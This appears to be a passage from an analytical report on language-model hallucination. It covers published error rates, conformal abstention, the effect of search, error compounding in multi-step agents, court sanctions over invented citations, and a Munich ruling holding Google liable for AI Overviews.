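The leading developers have reported large reductions in factual errors but seldom show how they achieved them. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), lower hallucination and better performance as an agent drove Argon's gains on the company's general index, where it scored 23 points above Google's previous model in that class. The article doesn't explain what Google changed. Argon makes few errors on AA-Omniscience and leaves many questions unanswered. Either a penalty for wrong answers in training or a filter that removes doubtful answers after the model has written them would produce this pattern.

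Blake (2026), in *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls*, reports that GPT-6.1 Terra lowered the rate of factual errors from 53.6% to 16.7% on OpenAI's tests at a low reasoning setting. The article doesn't give a method or an abstention rate, so the drop might reflect more knowledge, less guessing or both.

An earlier announcement has the same limitation. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was 35% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on a test of facts from memory and 55% lower on a test with search. Accuracy on a version of SimpleQA rose from 54.5% to 72.1%. These figures show progress in getting answers right, which a developer could achieve without making the model more willing to admit ignorance. To show the effect of honesty training, a developer would have to publish how often the same model answered correctly, answered wrongly and abstained before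 and after the training.

### Findings that would count against each view

Experiments can test whether the theorems explain the confabulations that people encounter, though they can't refute the theorems themselves. If developers trained a model with no search tool to avoid nearly all its errors while keeping nearly all its right answers, that would show that hardly any of those errors had been unavoidable. TruthRL partly achieved this. If the argument from limited memory is right, a model will keep giving some false statements the same confidence as facts unless it forgets some facts or gets more memory. Evidence against that argument would be a model of the same size that, after training with a confidence reward, separated false statements from facts almost perfectly without having forgotten any facts. Damani and colleagues' AUROC of 0.68 on new tests is too low to count as such evidence.

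The view that training and scoring cause confabulation would be hard to defend if changing the penalty during training didn't change how often models guess. So far, the rate of guessing has changed in every experiment that varied the reward for abstaining or the penalty for errors, including those of Kang, Mohamadi, Wei and their colleagues. The view would also be hard to defend if penalties removed right and wrong answers in equal proportion, because that would mean the models couldn't tell which answers to withhold. R-Tuning did remove them in equal proportion when applied to Llama, but the three-way reward didn't, so the result was due to R-Tuning's method.

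Poor transfer between subjects would be a more serious problem for this view. If a model had to learn to abstain separately in every subject, better scoring on the main benchmarks would reduce confabulation only in the subjects those benchmarks cover. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that abstention transfers poorly, while Wei and colleagues' results mostly suggest that it does transfer, but both sets of results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters.

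## What each view implies for deployment

Whether an organisation should use a system that sometimes confabulates depends on how often the system errs, how much harm an error does, and how easily someone can catch it. The cause of the errors matters mainly for planning, because it affects whether the error rate is likely to fall.

Suppose a company asks a model 1,000 questions. Each wrong answer that nobody catches costs €200. A human check costs €2 per answer and catches 90% of the errors. The table gives the total cost at two error rates.

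| Error rate | Without checking | With checking |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | €10,000 | €3,000 |
| 0.5% | €1,000 | €2,100 |

If an uncaught error costs €200, checking pays for itself when the error rate is above 2/(0.9 × 200), or about 1.1%. If an uncaught error costs €200,000, checking pays for itself at any rate above about one in 90,000. A better model could therefore end the need for checks in the first case, but probably not in the second, whichever view of confabulation is right.

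### The policy that fits each view

If errors are inevitable, outside checking has to be permanent, and a hospital, for example, shouldn't plan to drop its pharmacists' review when a better model arrives. But the computability theorems don't justify this policy everywhere. They guarantee only that a system will make some errors across infinitely many questions or, if it can abstain, leave some questions unanswered. Permanent checking makes sense where the error rate will stay high enough to make checking worthwhile, and no theorem gives that rate for a commercial assistant.

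If the trade-off is between errors and coverage, an operator can reduce errors by narrowing the subject or accepting more abstentions. A system that answers questions about 400 products from a complete catalogue has few gaps to fill with invented facts. It still has to recognise questions that the catalogue doesn't cover, and the operator needs somewhere to send those questions.

If training is the main cause, an organisation can wait for better models or choose carefully among current ones. Waiting means losing whatever the system would have contributed in the meantime. Choosing carefully can help immediately, since Claude Fable 5.1 made about four times as many errors on AA-Omniscience as Gemini 4 Carbon. Unlike most leaderboards, customers who choose models by error rate also give developers a reason to penalise guessing.

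An organisation can combine these policies. The hospital could pick a model that abstains readily, use it only for drug interactions, and keep the pharmacists.

### A guaranteed error rate

An operator can limit a system's error rate without knowing why it errs or whether its confidence is calibrated. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, adapted conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past cases to bound the errors on new ones. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) describes the procedure, in which the system abstains whenever its confidence score is below a threshold that the operator sets using questions with known answers.

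Suppose an operator wants wrong answers to at most 5% of questions and has 999 test questions. The standard rule is to choose the lowest threshold for which

(wrong answers + 1) / (test questions + 1) ≤ 5%

The table shows invented results.

| Threshold | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Left-hand side of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 | 210 | 21.1% |
| 0.50 | 850 | 95 | 9.6% |
| 0.70 | 760 | 58 | 5.9% |
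| 0.74 | 735 | 49 | 5.0% |
| 0.80 | 690 | 36 | 3.7% |

The operator picks 0.74. The extra 1 in the rule stands for the next question a user asks. Even if the system gets that question wrong, there will be at most 50 errors among the 1,000 questions. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, it is no more likely than any of them to be one of the errors.

The argument doesn't require a good model. Even if the confidence scores were useless, the guarantee would still hold, because the rule would raise the threshold until the system answered very little.

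The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, however. The 5% is a share of all questions, including those on which the system abstains, so 49 of the 735 answers, or 6.7%, are wrong. It is also an average, so the system could often be wrong about rare drugs if it is almost always right about common ones. The guarantee also depends on someone grading the test answers correctly. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use similarity to judge whether two answers match, and provide a way to calibrate that judgement.

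In experiments, the method reliably kept the hallucination rate within the chosen bound. On a dataset with long answers, it abstained less than methods based on the probability of the answer's wording, and it performed about as well as those methods on trivia.

*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a guarantee on how often the system answers. The method also uses the model's internal representations to measure how much its knowledge shaped an answer, and adjusts its confidence accordingly. Xu, Chen and colleagues report that 75% of the answers given were correct. A lawyer or a doctor could hardly rely on a system that is wrong in a quarter of its answers, even with the guarantee.

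The most important assumption is that future questions resemble the test questions. Suppose the system gives wrong answers to 2% of ordinary questions and 17% of questions about obscure subjects. If a fifth of the questions are about obscure subjects, the overall error rate is 5%. If three-fifths are, it rises to 11%, although the model has not changed. Suzuki and colleagues' proof that errors can become negligible depends on the same assumption, and Bowen Xu's objection about open worlds applies here too.

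Operators can reduce this risk by regularly repeating the test with recent questions. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) studies the problem as an adversarial bandit problem, where a system adjusts as feedback arrives, with no guarantee that the future will resemble the past. Adjusting this way requires feedback on whether answers were right, which users often can't give.

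### Checking against a source, a database or a proof

A system can check an answer against a source outside the model instead of estimating whether the answer is right. This is easiest when a complete record exists. For example, a program can look up every court decision cited in a brief and reject those that aren't in the official reports, regardless of how the model came up with them.

Formal proofs allow an even stricter check. A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a proof follows from the rules of logic and the stated axioms, so it will reject any invalid proof a model invents. Imamura's limit on coverage doesn't prevent this, because checking a finished proof is a routine computation even when no program can reliably find one. However, someone has to make sure that the formal statement expresses what the user meant to ask, and the method doesn't work for facts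 that can't be formally proved, such as a person's birthday.

Most questions fall between these cases. The evidence is somewhere on the web or in a collection of documents, and the system has to find and interpret it. If the system adds the passages it retrieves to the prompt, developers call the method retrieval-augmented generation.

### How much search helps

Web search reduces errors substantially on average, but the effect varies by subject. The table shows the hallucination rates, in percent, that Fan and colleagues measured in conversations where models had to cite sources.

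| Subject | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | The same, with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | The same, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research papers | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |

Search made little or no difference to GPT-5.2 on legal questions or to Claude on programming. On research papers and medical guidelines, it removed about two-thirds of Claude's hallucinations but only about a third of GPT-5.2's. Fan and colleagues suggest this difference arose because Claude cited more encyclopaedic pages, while GPT-5.2 more often found research papers, many of them PDFs that the models couldn't open.

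The gains look different on short questions. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives results for separate tests of memory and search:

| Model | Accuracy from memory | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% |

The two columns come from different questions, so the differences between them only roughly measure what search adds. Accuracy also doesn't separate wrong answers from abstentions, and Claude Opus 4.5 tends to abstain. Still, search seems to help most when a model lacks the answer, as one would expect if missing facts cause many of the errors.

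*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern when it gave five Qwen3 models web search results to help them detect and correct hallucinations. The models performed better and were uncertain less often. Weaker models gained more than stronger ones, but even with search they could do worse than the best models without it. The search results were sometimes incomplete or irrelevant, and weaker models had trouble using them.

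Specialised tools have the same problem. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues found that legal research systems with retrieval hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Those systems are older than today's models, but a lawyer who trusted them without checking would have made many mistakes.

The quality of the source limits what any system can achieve. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, a system that used only retrieval was about 98.6% accurate, but its robustness score was only 76.5% when 15% of the data was noise. A version that also learned continually scored 92.3% on robustness but was about two points less accurate. This setup is far from the perfect oracle in their theorem.

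Search therefore mainly addresses errors that occur because the model lacks a fact, which are the ones the statistical and memory arguments predict. Many of the remaining errors involve text that the system retrieved but misread, or never opened. Theorems about missing facts don't explain these errors, and better training or a second check against the page could remove many of them.

### Tasks with many steps

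An error rate that is acceptable for a single answer can be far too high for an agent that works through a long task. If each step has a probability p of going wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

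A system can err on no more than about one step in 2,000 if the chance of any error in a 100-step task is to stay below 5%. A model that answered "I don't know" at exactly the 1% of steps where it would have erred would make no errors, but it would still have to stop for help in 63% of 100-step tasks.

Real steps aren't independent. A false statement in one step can mislead the model in the next. In Fan and colleagues' tests, for example, models repeated wrong references in later turns. Errors can also cluster in hard tasks, which makes the formula too pessimistic. If one task in ten has a 10% error rate per step and the others have none, the average rate per step is still 1%, but only about 10% of 100-step tasks contain an error.

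Checks between steps greatly reduce the chance of an undetected error. If a check catches 90% of errors and the system then redoes those steps, about 0.1% of steps still go wrong unnoticed, so the chance of an undetected error in 100 steps drops from 63% to about 10%.

The timing of checks also matters. With a perfect check after every step, a system with a 1% error rate per step needs about 101 steps on average to finish a 100-step task correctly. If the only check comes at the end and doesn't show which step failed, the system has to start again after 63% of its attempts and needs about 273 steps on average.

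These figures depend on the second attempt being independent of the first and on the checker not sharing the model's mistakes. If a model always gives the same false birthday, asking it again won't reveal the error, but searching the civil register would.

Some tasks have built-in checks that can expose confabulations. A program that imports a nonexistent package usually fails when run, so an agent can notice the error and correct it. An invented figure in a market report causes no such failure, and every later calculation may depend on it.

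### Invented citations in court

In the 2023 case *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court questioned the cases, they submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty, mainly because the lawyers had stood by the citations instead of correcting them.

Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. On 17 May 2026 it contained 1,455 cases. By 10 October it contained 2,184, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

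Vaquill counted 587 American entries involving lawyers and 885 involving people who represented themselves. The lawyers' cases rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 for 2026 by October. The database can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain invented citations, because nobody knows how many such filings there are or how many invented citations went unnoticed.

Most entries for lawyers did not record a professional sanction. Vaquill found one in 116 of the 587. Where there was a dollar figure, the median was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000, though these amounts include legal fees as well as fines. Some consequences were more serious:

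- A federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months in June 2026, and indicated that they might have faced less if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised.
- A federal judge in New York imposed sanctions that ended a case and ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations, as reported in Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.
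- New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony in a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

Users of specialised products still have a duty to check the output. In *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a tool from the legal publisher Westlaw, and the appeals court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted providers.

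A debate about inevitability would be of little use to these lawyers, because they can look up each citation before signing even if no model could ever stop inventing cases. A fake quotation from a real case takes longer to find, but they can catch it by reading the source.

### The Munich ruling

Users of a search engine haven't signed anything, and the people harmed by a false statement may never have used the product. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich considered who is responsible in that situation, in a case about the AI Overviews that Google displays above its search results (LG München I, 2026).

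Two related publishing companies complained about the overviews Google showed when someone searched for their online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested. The overviews confirmed the suspicion, listed the supposed tricks and linked the publishers to a dubious business. None of the pages Google cited made that connection, and the first one listed didn't mention the publishers.

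Google argued that it was only displaying information from other websites, and that users could follow the links and check. The court disagreed on both points. It held that the overview was Google's own statement, because the system had combined and evaluated the pages in its own words and added claims that the pages didn't contain. It also held that being able to check a statement doesn't free its author from liability. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines that make sense by themselves, since many people read only the front page. The judges added that an overview would lose much of its usefulness if readers had to check every link.

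The court prohibited most of the disputed statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It rejected some of the publishers' requests and ordered them to pay a fifth of the court costs.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. The court reasoned that this type of injunction doesn't require fault, so Google could not have avoided it just by proving that every language model sometimes errs. The court also found that Google could have compared the overview with the pages it was based on, the same kind of check Kalai and Vempala suggest for errors about a supplied document.

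The court did not decide whether Google must check an overview before anyone complains. It considered limiting the duty to reported problems, but the publishers had already reported theirs in February, by email and through Google's form. The ruling is a temporary measure by a regional court, and Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reports that Google said in June it would appeal. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) quotes a statement in which the company repeated that people can "dig deeper and verify."

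### How society handles other fallible sources

People rely on doctors, engineers and accountants without expecting them to be infallible. They demand qualifications, ask for second opinions, and hold professionals liable for careless mistakes. This works partly because different experts tend to make different mistakes and often show when they are unsure. A confabulation usually reads like any other answer, and a popular model can give the same false answer to a million people. Asking the same model again is therefore much less useful than asking another doctor.

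Medical tests are a closer comparison, because their error rates can be measured in advance. Suppose a hypothetical test detects 99% of cases of a disease and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. If 1% of 10,000 people have the disease, the test flags 99 sick people and 495 healthy ones, so only one positive result in six is correct. In a clinic where half of the patients have the disease, 95% of positive results are correct. Doctors still use such tests, but they follow a positive result with a different test and consider the patient's risk factors.

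The same arithmetic applies to a confabulation detector. If a model errs on 1% of questions and the detector catches 99% of the errors but also flags 5% of the correct answers, five of every six alarms are false. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may stop reading them carefully. A company using such a detector therefore has to test it on its own customers' questions, with errors as common in the test as they are in real use.
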